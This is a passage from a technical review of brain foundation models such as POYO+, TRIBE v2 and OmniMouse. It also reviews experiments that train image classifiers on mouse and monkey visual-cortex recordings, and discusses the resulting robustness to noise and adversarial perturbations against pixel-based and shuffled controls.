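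Pretraining usually improved the decoding of behaviour. POYO is a Transformer that treats each spike as a token, and POYO+ is a later version that learns several decoding tasks at once. Pretrained POYO+ explained 68 percent of the variation in licking, compared with 56 percent for POYO trained on one session. It predicted the mouse's choice with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for single-session POYO. But a convolutional network trained on one session did slightly better than pretrained POYO+ on whisker movement (0.389 to 0.380).

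Andre and colleagues' results for predicting neural activity were more mixed, and don't support their claim that the pretrained models beat the single-session ones on every measure. They scored models by the share of deviance explained, where 0 is no better than predicting each neuron's average rate and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Filling in hidden neurons | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on one session | 0.176 | 0.158 |
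| Pretrained by hiding moments in time | 0.157 | 0.177 |
| Pretrained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.191 | 0.131 |

Each pretrained model did well on one task and poorly on the other. Zhang and colleagues' model, trained mostly to predict the activity of hidden neurons, was good at that but poor at forecasting.

The clearest failure was in recognizing anatomy. Andre and colleagues used a small classifier to predict which of ten broad brain regions a neuron was in from its embedding. They scored it with F1, which counts both missed and false identifications and would be about 0.1 for random guesses. Models pretrained to decode behaviour or predict activity scored between 0.12 and 0.17. The same classifier scored 0.38 when given only simple statistics about the intervals between a neuron's spikes, with no pretraining. The comparison is a little unfair to the pretrained models, because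 researchers had to fit the models' embeddings afresh in each new animal. But the spikes did contain information about brain region, and NuCLR, a model designed to find stable features of individual neurons, reached 0.63.

Each model kept the information its training task needed and could lose information as basic as whether a neuron was in the cerebellum, so training on many mice did not give every model a general "brain prior." All of the mice also did the same task in similar equipment, so the benchmark measures transfer to new animals but not to new situations.

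### TRIBE v2 and its borrowed priors

Human data come mostly from brain scanners. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language. Meta announced the model in March in *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) and released it with its code. The dataset totals 1,118 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The paper's breakdown shows that the model was trained on 452 hours from 25 of them and that the other 695 were used for testing, although The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* reports that it was trained on all 720.

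TRIBE v2 uses three pretrained AI models to process what a person reads, hears and sees. Llama 3.2 processes the transcript, Wav2Vec-BERT the sound and V-JEPA 2 the video. Their weights stay frozen, so training on the brain scans does not change them. TRIBE v2 takes features from all three models twice a second. A Transformer combines 100 seconds of these features, and a layer specific to each person turns the result into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the cortex and in 8,802 voxels deeper in the brain.

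In a tenth of the training steps, a general layer replaces the person-specific one, so the model can make predictions for people it has no data from (zero-shot predictions). d'Ascoli and colleagues compared these predictions with the average response of each new group and found that they correlated with it better than most individuals' own scans did. In the dataset with the best scanner, the correlation was nearly 0.4, about twice that of the median person.

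This is less impressive than it sounds, because a single scan is so noisy. A correlation of 0.2 means a person's scan shares only 4 percent of its variance with the group average, and 0.4 means 16 percent. The model predicts a typical response without scanner noise, so it can match the group average better than most individual scans do and still miss most of the variation in that average.

After fine-tuning on at most an hour of data from each new person, the model predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained only on that person's data.

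TRIBE v2 also reproduced the results of some classic experiments. It was trained on films, short clips and podcasts, but when shown pictures flashed for one second, it predicted the strongest responses to faces, places, bodies and written characters in the regions known to respond to each. It also predicted more activity on the left side of the brain for sentences than for lists of words.

This is generalization to a new kind of stimulus, but the brain data may not explain much of it. V-JEPA 2 and Llama had already learned from far more video and text than the scanned people ever saw. The training set contains only about 59,000 sentences, far too few for a network to learn English from. Extracting features from the three AI models took a day on 128 graphics processors, while training on the brain data took a day on one. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 beat a linear model given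 the same features, which shows that the Transformer helped. To find out how much came from the three networks' pretraining, one would need to train TRIBE v2 on features from untrained versions of them.

To save memory, the researchers averaged the borrowed video features over the whole frame, which discards information about where things are. They expect this to make predictions worse in early visual areas, where each neuron responds to a small part of the scene.

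Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of training data, with no sign of levelling off. The comparison used four people and varied the hours recorded from each, so it is evidence that longer recordings help, but it does not measure the effect of adding more people.

### Better at predicting brains, not at AI tasks

The skill that carries over in all four projects is predicting other brains or decoding behaviour from them. None of the projects tested whether a network became better at recognizing objects, understanding speech or any other task that AI engineers care about. In TRIBE v2, the scans could not have improved the vision, speech or language models, because training never changed their weights. Instead, priors from AI help predict brains. Brain-tuned speech models do the reverse by letting the scans change the speech model itself.

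Meta says researchers could use TRIBE v2 to build better AI systems, but the paper includes no experiment that tests this. OmniMouse would be easier to test, since its video encoder learned only from mouse data and researchers could try its features on an image-recognition task.

Mineault and colleagues propose a different use for models of brain activity and behaviour, which is to put them in virtual bodies as simulations of whole animals. OmniMouse decodes behaviour, but only running and pupil changes, and Willeke and colleagues say it is unclear whether their approach would work for anything more complex. TRIBE v2 models the brain as a passive observer and does not predict behaviour.

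### A data budget

Hours are the simplest way to compare these datasets, though an hour of fMRI and an hour of calcium imaging contain very different data. The figure for OmniMouse is an estimate. Its 150 billion readings average about 48,000 per neuron, which at 6 to 14 readings a second means sessions of roughly one to two and a quarter hours.

| Dataset | Subjects | Hours | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
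| OmniMouse | 73 mice | roughly 300 to 700 | 3.1 million neurons, including repeats |
| BrainWideBench | 139 mice | over 600 | over 600,000 neurons before quality checks |
| TRIBE v2, training | 25 people | 452 | 29,286 brain locations |
| TRIBE v2, testing | 695 people | 666 | 29,286 brain locations |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project (planned) | about 100 people | about 14,000 | MRI and MEG |

The variety of stimuli matters as well as the hours of recording when training a network to learn how brains respond to the world. TRIBE v2's 452 hours of training scans cover only about 101 hours of different video and 113 hours of audio, because several people watched or listened to the same material.

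Repetition is useful because it reduces noise. Suppose everything in a person's scan that differs from the group's response is noise. If the scan correlates with the true shared response at 0.2, its noise has 24 times the variance of its signal. Researchers would have to average about 100 such scans to reach a correlation of 0.9, according to the noise ceiling formula √[S / (S + σ²/N)], where S is the signal variance, σ² is the noise variance and N is the number of scans. Researchers often compromise by repeating test material more than training material. In one of TRIBE v2's datasets, people saw each training clip three times and each test clip ten times.

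Extra hours of recording also help less if the signals change over time. When Andre and colleagues trained models on the early part of a session and tested them on the late part, the models predicted neurons' activity so poorly that their scores barely differed. They suspect that the signals drift during a session, so that a label no longer reliably refers to the same neuron. They switched to alternating five-minute blocks for training and testing.

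Most of the data goes toward learning the core, because readouts need little data to fit. An hour or less of data was enough to adapt TRIBE v2 to a new person. The model needs less data for its core because it uses features from AI models, but a core built that way is unlikely to contain priors that AI lacks.

The Stanford Digital Brain Project is the largest planned attempt to collect more human data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university announced the project in November 2026 and that private donors are funding it. Over five years, the team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people and train a foundation model on the data. It will combine high-resolution fMRI with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and can track changes millisecond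 by millisecond.

That would be about 31 times as many hours as TRIBE v2 trained on, and about 140 hours per person, which is within the range that Mineault and colleagues recommend for fMRI. But TRIBE v2's four most heavily scanned people already average 67 hours each, so 140 hours is only about twice that, and some of those hours will be MEG. If accuracy keeps growing with the logarithm of hours per person, doubling the hours will not improve it much.

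Heavily scanning 100 people instead of four could bring a bigger benefit, particularly if each person watches something different. The model could then learn from up to 14,000 hours of material, compared with at most 140 if everyone watched the same films. Using the same films would, however, let the team separate noise from real differences between people.

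## Training image classifiers to match primary visual cortex

Two overlapping teams have tested whether training a network on recordings from V1 makes it better at classifying images. Li and colleagues used mice in 2019, and Safarani and colleagues used macaques in 2021. Both teams trained their networks to classify undamaged pictures and tested them on pictures with noise or other damage. The recordings helped in both experiments, but another group later matched the mouse result on several tests using only the pictures' pixels. All of these networks are small by current standards, so their scores are useful mainly for comparison with their own controls.

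### A similarity matrix from mouse V1

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools make it possible to record thousands of their neurons at once, although mouse vision is less sophisticated than ours. They needed a target that did not depend on which neurons they happened to record. For each picture i, they listed the neurons' responses, weighted by reliability, subtracted the average list for all pictures, and scaled the result to length 1. If eᵢ is this scaled list, the similarity of pictures i and j is

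Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ.

This is the cosine of the two patterns of response, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same).

The similarities varied much less between recording sessions, even in different mice, than between repeated showings of one picture. Different samples of V1 neurons therefore give roughly the same similarity matrix, so the matrix a network learns to copy is not specific to one mouse.

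The mice saw most of the pictures only once, so Li and colleagues calculated the similarities from the predictions of their denoising encoding model, a three-layer convolutional network. They gave less weight to neurons the model predicted poorly and averaged the results over eight recording sessions. The final target covered 5,000 pictures, or about 12.5 million pairs.

### The loss for one pair of pictures

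The network being regularized was ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained to sort greyscale versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. Each training step used a batch of these photographs to calculate the classification loss L_task, then a batch of pairs from the separate set of pictures the mice had seen to calculate L_similarity. The total loss was L_task + α · L_similarity, as in other neural regularization.

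For one pair, the similarity loss is

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_neural)]².

Suppose the neural similarity is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2. Then

(0.203 − 0.693)² = 0.24.

Li and colleagues set α to 20 in their main experiments, so this pair would contribute 4.8. For comparison, a network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a classification loss of about 2.3 per picture.

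The loss is the squared difference between the two similarities after applying arctanh, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1. If the neural similarity is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2, the loss is (0.203 − 0.693)² ≈ 0.24. If they are 0.95 and 0.55, the difference is still 0.4, but the loss is (0.618 − 1.832)² ≈ 1.47, about six times as much. An error of a given size therefore counts more for pairs that V1 represents almost identically.

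Nobody knew in advance which layer of the network should correspond to V1, so Li and colleagues compared five layers with the mouse data and learned a weight for each during training, with the weights adding up to 1. One layer, most often an early one, usually ended up with all the weight, so training directly pushed only that layer to match the mouse data.

They matched similarities because a linear readout can predict every neuron's responses correctly even from a representation whose geometry is quite different from the brain's.

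### Results with the mouse data

With the strongest random noise added to the test pictures, the network trained with mouse data classified about 50 percent correctly, compared with about 20 percent for the same network trained without that data. The network trained with mouse data was slightly less accurate on clean pictures. The benefit grew with α, and a larger network benefited in the same way on a dataset with 100 classes.

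Li and colleagues also trained two kinds of control network. One was trained to match a shuffled version of the mouse similarity matrix, and the other to match similarities from the layer of VGG-19, an ordinary image classifier, that earlier work had found to be most like V1. Both controls were more robust to noise than the network with no similarity target, but less robust than the one trained with mouse data.

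They then tested the networks against adversarial perturbations. For each of 1,000 pictures, they searched for the smallest perturbation that caused a mistake. One measure of its size was the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Similarity target | Median smallest perturbation (L∞) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.0028 |
| Shuffled mouse matrix | 0.0030 |
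| Mouse matrix | 0.0034 |

The mouse data made the network about a third harder to fool, but the shuffled matrix produced more than half of that improvement, so much of it did not depend on how V1 responded to particular pictures. All four figures are also smaller than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial pictures, reached 0.029 at the time, more than eight times the figure for the mouse data. However, it was designed for this measure and does worse on others. In later tests by Li and colleagues, the mouse data improved robustness on three of four measures.

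When Li and colleagues trained a network with similarities measured directly from the mice, without the encoding model, the benefit under noise was smaller. They did not test that network against adversarial attacks. They conclude that the recordings need a good denoiser, but the encoding model could also have contributed its own bias.

### Co-training with monkey neurons

Safarani and colleagues used co-training instead of similarity matching. They trained VGG-19 both to classify greyscale pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and to predict the responses of their 458 macaque V1 neurons. They attached the neural readouts to the fifth of the network's 16 convolutional layers, so the recordings could affect only the first five.

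Instead of choosing the balance between the tasks by hand, they let training adjust it:

L = L_class / σ_c² + L_neural / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n.

L_class measures classification error, and L_neural is the squared error in predicting the neurons' responses. Raising σ_n reduces the weight of the neural task but also raises the log σ_n term, which penalizes reducing that weight too far. For a given L_neural, the total loss is smallest when σ_n² = L_neural. A task's weight therefore grows as its errors shrink.

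The tests used 14 kinds of image damage that did not appear in training, each at five levels of severity. Co-training improved accuracy on nine of the 14, mainly noise, blur and digital damage such as heavy compression. It did not improve accuracy on weather effects such as snow and fog.

Safarani and colleagues summarized each network's robustness with a score. For each kind of damage, they divided the network's accuracy by that of the network trained only to classify, then averaged these ratios.

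| Training | Robustness score | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 100% | 49.3% |
| With predicted V1 responses | 118% | 46.3% |
| With real V1 responses | 109% | not reported |
| With shuffled predicted responses | 98% | 44.7% |

A score of 118 percent means that the network's accuracy was 1.18 times that of the ordinary network. If noise cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 20 percent, a network with that score would be 23.6 percent accurate. On clean pictures, the network trained to match visual cortex was three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

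Shuffling the responses removed the whole benefit here but only part of it in the mouse experiment, so the improvement here depended on the network learning which response went with which picture. Among networks trained with different proportions of the two tasks, those that predicted V1 better also tended to be more robust, even after accounting for accuracy on clean pictures. This relationship was about 200 times as steep as in networks trained on shuffled responses.

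The smaller improvement from real responses may be more informative, because the network was trained on the monkeys' recorded responses rather than an encoding model's predictions. A shuffled control for the real responses would make the evidence stronger. Safarani and colleagues suggest that predicted responses worked better because they contain no noise and are available for the classification images themselves.

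### Learning from a robust teacher

The modest improvement could mean that co-training is a poor way to pass on robustness, or that the V1 data had little robustness to give. To find out, Safarani and colleagues replaced the monkey with an artificial teacher that they knew to be robust. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a network on an equal mix of clean and damaged pictures, with a penalty if its fifth layer responded differently to differently damaged versions of one picture. They then froze the first five layers and retrained the rest on clean pictures.
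2. They added readouts that predicted the 458 V1 neurons from the fifth layer, and recorded these predictions for the clean training pictures.
3. They trained a new network to classify the clean pictures and reproduce the teacher's predictions.

The student was trained only on clean pictures, yet it was nearly as robust as its teacher against most kinds of damage. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 49.6 percent, about the same as the ordinary network's. Co-training can therefore transfer robustness through the teacher's responses to clean pictures alone, even when those responses are only 458 numbers per picture.

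This suggests that the monkey data, or the model used to predict them, limited the improvement. But the teacher had advantages over a monkey because it had been trained on the same kinds of damage that appeared in the test and had the same architecture as the student. In Abnar and colleagues' distillation experiments, students also took on a teacher's bias more easily when the two had similar architectures.

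### What the co-trained layer responds to

Safarani and colleagues also tried to find out what the monkey data had changed. They recorded the fifth layer's activity for a noisy picture, then searched for a new picture, with a limited amount of contrast, that would produce similar activity. This limit makes the search put contrast where it affects the layer most.

Near the original picture, the component of the picture in each direction shrinks to a fraction

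λ / (λ + γ)

of its original size. Here λ measures how sensitive the layer is to changes in that direction, and γ grows as the limit on contrast gets tighter. With γ = 1, a component with λ = 9 keeps 90 percent of its size, while one with λ = 0.25 keeps only 20 percent.

Reconstructions from the ordinary network contained much of the noise, while those from the monkey-trained network had less noise and clearer edges and outlines. For 70 clean photographs, its reconstructions also had more of their contrast in the areas where a model of human gaze predicts people will look. This fits a theory that V1 helps direct attention to conspicuous parts of a scene. Reconstructions from the robust teacher emphasized these areas less, so the two networks may be robust for different reasons. However, the researchers have not shown that emphasizing these areas causes the robustness.

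### Shuffled recordings can improve accuracy too

Most neural regularization has aimed to make networks more robust. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues also wanted better accuracy on ordinary pictures in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022). They thought similarity matching was too coarse for small recordings, because it compares a whole layer of the network with the hundred or so neurons that happen to be near the electrodes.

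The method, Deep CCA (deep canonical correlation analysis), uses two small additional networks. One receives the classifier's activity in response to a picture, and the other receives the recorded V1 responses to the same picture. Each reduces its input to ten numbers, and training maximizes the correlation between the two sets. The method can therefore ignore unreliable neurons, as well as features of the classifier that have no counterpart in the recordings. The data came from three anaesthetized monkeys and covered 956 pictures, with responses averaged over 20 showings.

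The regularizer raised a small classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.4 to 52.3 percent. The classifier's mistakes were also more sensible, such as confusing a mouse with a hamster, another small mammal. It chose a class in the right broad group 64.5 percent of the time, up from 59 percent.

When Pirlot and colleagues shuffled the recordings, accuracy came within 0.4 points of the result with correctly paired data, so more than 90 percent of the gain did not depend on the correct pairing. Replacing the recordings with random numbers worked nearly as well. The gain also almost disappeared in ResNet-50, a stronger network, where the best setting raised accuracy only from 68.1 to 68.6 percent.

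The network trained on correctly paired recordings resisted moderate adversarial attacks better than the one trained on shuffled recordings, though the two were about equally accurate on clean pictures.

Pirlot and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how each pixel affects the error and changes all the pixels in a single step. This weak attack can miss much smaller perturbations that would also fool the network. Their result is encouraging but does not show that the network would withstand stronger attacks.

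### A preference for coarse detail

Zhe Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues returned to the mouse-trained and monkey-trained networks in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023) to find out why they were robust. They first retested the networks with stronger attacks. Training with mouse data raised the average perturbation needed to fool the network from 1.34 to 3.09 grey levels out of 255, and training with monkey data raised it from 1.93 to 2.64. The improvement held up, though the figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019 because these attacks had to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

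They suspected that the networks had learned to rely on low spatial frequencies, the broad areas of light and dark in a picture. Random noise contains a lot of high frequencies, which carry fine detail, so it should interfere less with a network that depends less on that detail.

To test this, they made hybrid images that combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another from a different class, and varied the frequency at which one picture took over from the other. The reversal frequency is the frequency at which a network is equally likely to choose either picture's class. A lower value means the network needs less of the coarse picture to identify it. In the table, 1 is the highest frequency the image can contain.

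| Network | Reversal frequency without V1 data | With V1 data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, mouse data | 0.528 | 0.371 |
| VGG-19, monkey data | 0.426 | 0.376 |

The adversarial perturbations showed the same difference between species. For each network, the researchers measured the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies. Training with mouse data lowered this frequency from 0.442 to 0.316 of the sampling frequency, while training with monkey data lowered it only from 0.316 to 0.306.

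Both V1-trained networks also improved most on images with mainly high-frequency damage. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues classify snow, frost and fog as low-frequency damage, which may explain why the monkey data did not help with weather effects.

If relying on coarse detail makes a network more robust, blurring its input images should also help. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a fixed blur applied to its input became about as robust as several networks built with more elaborate methods, though too much blur made it less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard dataset of larger photographs, how much networks relied on low frequencies, which carry coarse detail, explained less of the difference in robustness between them.

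*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that units in robust networks are more like macaque V1 neurons in their preferred spatial frequencies than units in non-robust networks are. Training for robustness can therefore produce some resemblance to V1 without training on neural recordings.

Coarse detail probably doesn't fully explain the monkey result. Safarani and colleagues filtered noisy pictures to match the frequency content of their co-trained network's reconstructions. The filtered pictures still had more noise and weaker edges than the reconstructions, so the network was doing more than filtering by frequency. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) also examines how spatial frequency reliance relates to adversarial robustness in networks guided by neural data.

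The species may differ partly because the experimenters showed the pictures at different sizes. Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree of the visual field, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe. The mice saw pictures about 67.5 degrees tall, so their neurons preferred

0.04 × 67.5 = 2.7 cycles per picture.

Macaque V1 neurons prefer about 2.43 cycles per degree, and the pictures shown to the monkeys were 6.7 degrees tall, which gives 16.3 cycles per picture. The mouse data therefore favoured much coarser detail.

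By the same arithmetic, if the mice had seen the pictures at half the size, the preferred detail would have been even coarser, at 1.35 cycles per picture. The bias the network learned therefore depends on the distance to the screen as well as on the mouse. This gives engineers a reason to treat picture size as a setting to tune, and it makes the result harder to describe simply as the mouse's prior.

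### Replacing the mouse with pixels

In 2019, Li and colleagues wrote that if someone discovered why neural regularization worked, engineers might be able to get the benefit without large recordings. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, came close to doing this for the mouse experiment. They calculated the similarities between pictures from pixels alone, and these had a correlation of 0.83 with the similarities from the V1 encoding model.

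They then put pixel similarities into the same loss in place of the neural ones. This improved robustness to random noise and to one adversarial attack, but not to perturbations designed on another network. The V1 similarities covered a wider range than the pixel similarities, so Attias and colleagues tried exaggerating the differences with a threshold:

- above 0.8, the target is close to 1;
- below −0.8, the target is close to −1;
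- in between, the target is 0.

With this change, the network matched the one trained with mouse data on random noise and the adversarial attack, and it also became more robust to perturbations designed on another network. The change required no recordings, and even 100 pictures produced a clear benefit.

The threshold works because a slightly damaged picture is still very similar to the original in its pixels. Suppose someone adds random noise with half the variance of the picture itself. The similarity between the clean and noisy versions is then about

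1 / √(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.82,

which is just above the threshold. Training the network to represent such pairs almost identically therefore teaches it to ignore small changes, while the target of 0 keeps unrelated pictures apart. As with the V1 data, the effect was mainly in the early layers, and the network came to rely more on low frequencies.

Neither regularizer helped against SimBA, an attack that makes small changes to an image one at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the right answer.

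### How much the pixel result explains

The pixel result weakens Li and colleagues' explanation for the improvement they measured in 2019, though the improvement itself stands. They attributed the robustness to a representation that evolved in the mouse brain. If pixel similarities and a threshold produce the same robustness, the experiment gives little reason to think that the network acquired anything specific to mice, and there is little practical reason to record mouse V1 for this benefit.

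Shuffling removes all information about which pictures are alike, including information available from the pictures themselves. Beating a shuffled control therefore shows that the training target has to fit the pictures, but not that it has to come from a brain. A better control would use a simple calculation from the same pictures as the target, such as pixel similarity or the output of a blur filter.

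The encoding model may be partly responsible for the resemblance to pixels. Its similarities correlated at 0.73 with those measured in the mice and averaged over repeats, below the 0.83 correlation with pixels. This comparison is rough because noise lowers the 0.73 figure and the two groups trained separate models. But a shallow convolutional network could easily preserve pixel similarity by itself. This might also partly explain why the denoised target worked better than the raw recordings.

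The monkey results are less affected. Attias and colleagues did not try to replace Safarani and colleagues' monkey responses, and the monkey-trained network had a weaker preference for coarse detail. Researchers could test a replacement by co-training the same network to predict the outputs of 458 simple image filters instead of the responses of 458 neurons. If it became just as robust, the monkey recordings would be unnecessary too. Pirlot and colleagues' finding that correctly paired data improved robustness needs a similar test.

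Attias and colleagues also used only black-box attacks, which do not require access to the network's weights. The pixel method might not protect as well as the mouse data against the stronger attacks that Li and colleagues had used, which do require that access.

These experiments also do not show whether V1 data help a network learn new tasks from fewer examples. In 2019, Li and colleagues mentioned promising early results on this and on transfer to new kinds of pictures, but gave no numbers.

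### Building in a V1-like feature by hand

In *Mice to Machines*, Qazi, Jalil and Iqbal (2025) add a fixed layer called NeuRN to their networks, inspired by how neurons in mouse visual cortex adjust their responses to contrast. The layer replaces each pixel with the standard deviation of the pixels around it, divided by the largest such value in the picture. This makes flat areas dark and edges bright, whatever their original colours. They use neural recordings only to compare the networks' features with the mouse's, not for training.

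The researchers trained ten architectures, with and without NeuRN, on one set of digits and tested them on another. The four sets included handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. NeuRN improved accuracy in about two thirds of the 120 comparisons, but the results varied widely. It helped all ten networks when they were trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds and tested on house numbers, raising the accuracy of one version of ResNet-50 from 17.2 to 31.3 percent. But when the same network was trained on one set of plain handwritten digits and tested on another, NeuRN lowered its accuracy from 78.7 to 31.4 percent.

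A layer that discards colour and brightness helps when they are misleading but can hurt when they are useful. Qazi and colleagues designed this inductive bias themselves. They compared each network only with the same network without NeuRN, so an ordinary edge filter might have worked just as well.

### Compared with other ways to make networks robust

Methods designed specifically for robustness still perform better. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Attias and colleagues compared their pixel regularizer with three networks that other researchers had trained for robustness between 2019 and 2021. The regularizer did worse than these networks on corrupted images, and Attias and colleagues say it does not match the best specialized defences. Neural regularization with mouse V1 performs about as well as the pixel regularizer, so it probably does worse than the specialized methods too.

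Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and training on damaged pictures works best when engineers know what damage to expect. Neural regularization doesn't require them to anticipate the damage, but it roughly doubled the training time in Li and colleagues' experiment, not counting the time needed to record from the mice. They suggested combining it with adversarial training, which would show whether V1 data add anything to a network that is already robust.

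## Matching higher visual cortex, and whether brain-likeness brings robustness

V1 responds mostly to edges and other simple features, which may be why pixel similarities could replace the mouse recordings. Pixel similarities should be a poorer substitute for recordings from IT. Photographs of a dog from the front and from behind can have little in common pixel by pixel, yet IT has to support recognizing the dog in both. IT activity also predicts primates' behavior very accurately when they recognize objects. If recordings can pass on the brain's way of generalizing about objects, IT is a better place to look for it than V1.

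### Aligning a network with monkey IT

The main experiment is by Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They recorded from IT in six macaques with implanted electrode arrays. They started with CORnet-S, a compact network whose blocks are meant to correspond to successive visual areas. It had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and they trained all of it further, both to keep classifying objects correctly and to make its "IT" layer more like the recordings. They held out some of the animals for testing.

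Their measure of likeness was centred kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate it, one subtracts each unit's average response over all the pictures and multiplies the responses to every pair of pictures together. This gives a similarity matrix K for the network, with entries Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ, where xᵢ is the list of responses to picture i. The recordings give a matrix L in the same way. CKA is the cosine of the two matrices:

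CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of pictures. It is 1 if the two representations are the same apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale. Unlike a linear readout, CKA doesn't let the researcher amplify a feature that the network represents only weakly.

After training, the networks' IT layers were more like IT in monkeys whose recordings had not been used for training, on two sets of images with different statistics. Across a range of training settings, the networks that were more like IT were also harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, and their mistakes on individual images were more like people's. The similarity to human mistakes is the best evidence here that the networks took on some of the primate's bias.

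However, the improvements did not extend to object categories missing from the IT recordings, where a general primate prior about objects should also help. They did carry over to pictures with different statistics, so the network had learned more than the particular pictures the monkeys saw.

CKA itself may be part of the reason. *Dogs aren't Cars* criticizes it for mixing two things, agreement about categories and agreement about individual pictures. A small example shows how badly they can come apart. Take four pictures, two neurons and two network units, with all the averages already at zero:

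| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left, bright background | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog facing right, dark background | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Car facing left, dark background | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Car facing right, bright background | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

Neuron 1 and unit 1 both distinguish dogs from cars. Neuron 2 responds to the direction the object faces and unit 2 to the background, and across these pictures the two are uncorrelated. Yet

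CKA = 1296 / 1312 ≈ 0.99.

A network trained to raise its CKA with IT could therefore achieve most of the increase by separating the recorded categories as strongly as IT does. That would help with those categories but do little for others, which is the pattern Dapello and colleagues found. This is only a possible explanation, and CKA did identify the right architecture when Han and colleagues tested it on artificial networks.

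The attacks were also very weak by the standards of robustness research. In the main comparison, Dapello and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/1020 of the range from black to white, or a quarter of one grey level. Adversarial training on ImageNet commonly allows 4/255, 16 times as much. A strong recent example, a Transformer called Swin-L, correctly classifies 79.7 percent of clean photographs and 62.3 percent under a standard set of attacks of that size. Matching IT made networks more robust, but it isn't competitive with adversarial training as a defence.

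### Shuffled controls and human scans

*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) co-trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of seven areas of human visual cortex, from V1 to regions near the end of the object-recognition pathway. The data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of high-resolution fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. The experiment included both shuffled and random-target controls.

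The networks guided by later areas were more robust to adversarial attack than those guided by early ones. All of them were more robust than an ordinary network, a network guided by random signals, and networks guided by shuffled responses from V1 or from a late area. If extra training targets simply helped in general, that would not explain why the source of the data mattered so much.

The same group then tested whether the benefit came from a preference for coarse detail, as it largely seems to in the mouse experiment. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, they measured how much each network relied on two bands of spatial frequencies: the coarsest detail, below 3.5 cycles per picture, and a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles that people depend on to recognize objects. Networks that relied more on either band were more robust, with rank correlations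 of 0.87 for coarse detail and 0.98 for the middle band. The correlations alone would suggest that the middle band explained the robustness.

But giving networks these preferences directly did not have the same effect. The researchers scrambled everything outside a chosen band in 30 or 50 percent of the training pictures, which made the networks rely more on that band. Networks pushed towards the middle band became less robust than ordinary ones. Networks pushed towards coarse detail became slightly more robust at best, even though their preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-guided networks. They also showed little or no increase in similarity to human brain responses.

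So the later areas seem to provide something that a blur filter does not, though it may not have to come from a brain. A useful further control would be to guide the network with a late layer of another artificial network, chosen to be as robust as the brain-guided ones, and see whether the benefit is the same.

A recent attempt with monkey recordings was less successful. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) matched three parts of a small network simultaneously to macaque V1, V4 (an intermediate visual area) and IT. They trained the network to classify CIFAR-100 images and tested it on 19 kinds of image damage not included in training. With Deep CCA, the method Pirlot and colleagues used with V1, matching all three areas produced no statistically reliable improvement on any of the 19. Matching IT alone helped with two, pixelation and JPEG compression.

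They also tried two other losses. InfoNCE makes the network's response to a picture more similar to the recorded response to that picture than to the responses to other pictures. It helped with at most two kinds of damage. VICReg makes matching responses more similar while keeping the features varied and not redundant. It helped with four kinds: contrast, colour saturation, fog and frost.

In this study, the Deep CCA network trained on correctly paired neural data was no more robust than an ordinary network trained without neural data. Shuffling the pairs made it much worse on every kind of damage, which shows that wrong targets do harm in this case but not that correct ones help. On a few kinds of damage, the VICReg network both beat the ordinary network and did worse when its pairs were shuffled. Shuffling made no difference to InfoNCE.

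Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons why Dapello and colleagues got better results, including their use of a deeper network pretrained on ImageNet and of pictures showing single objects from a narrow range of categories. The tests also differed, since Dapello and colleagues used adversarial attacks. Jain and colleagues used all of their neural data for training, leaving none to test whether their network became more like a monkey's brain in general or only fitted those recordings.

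### Whether neurons in IT are robust

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that the brain has robustness to pass on. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, found that neurons in high visual areas respond to tiny changes to a picture. Researchers had tended to assume that these neurons ignore such changes, because people are hard to fool with them. Dapello and James DiCarlo worked on both this study and the IT alignment experiment.

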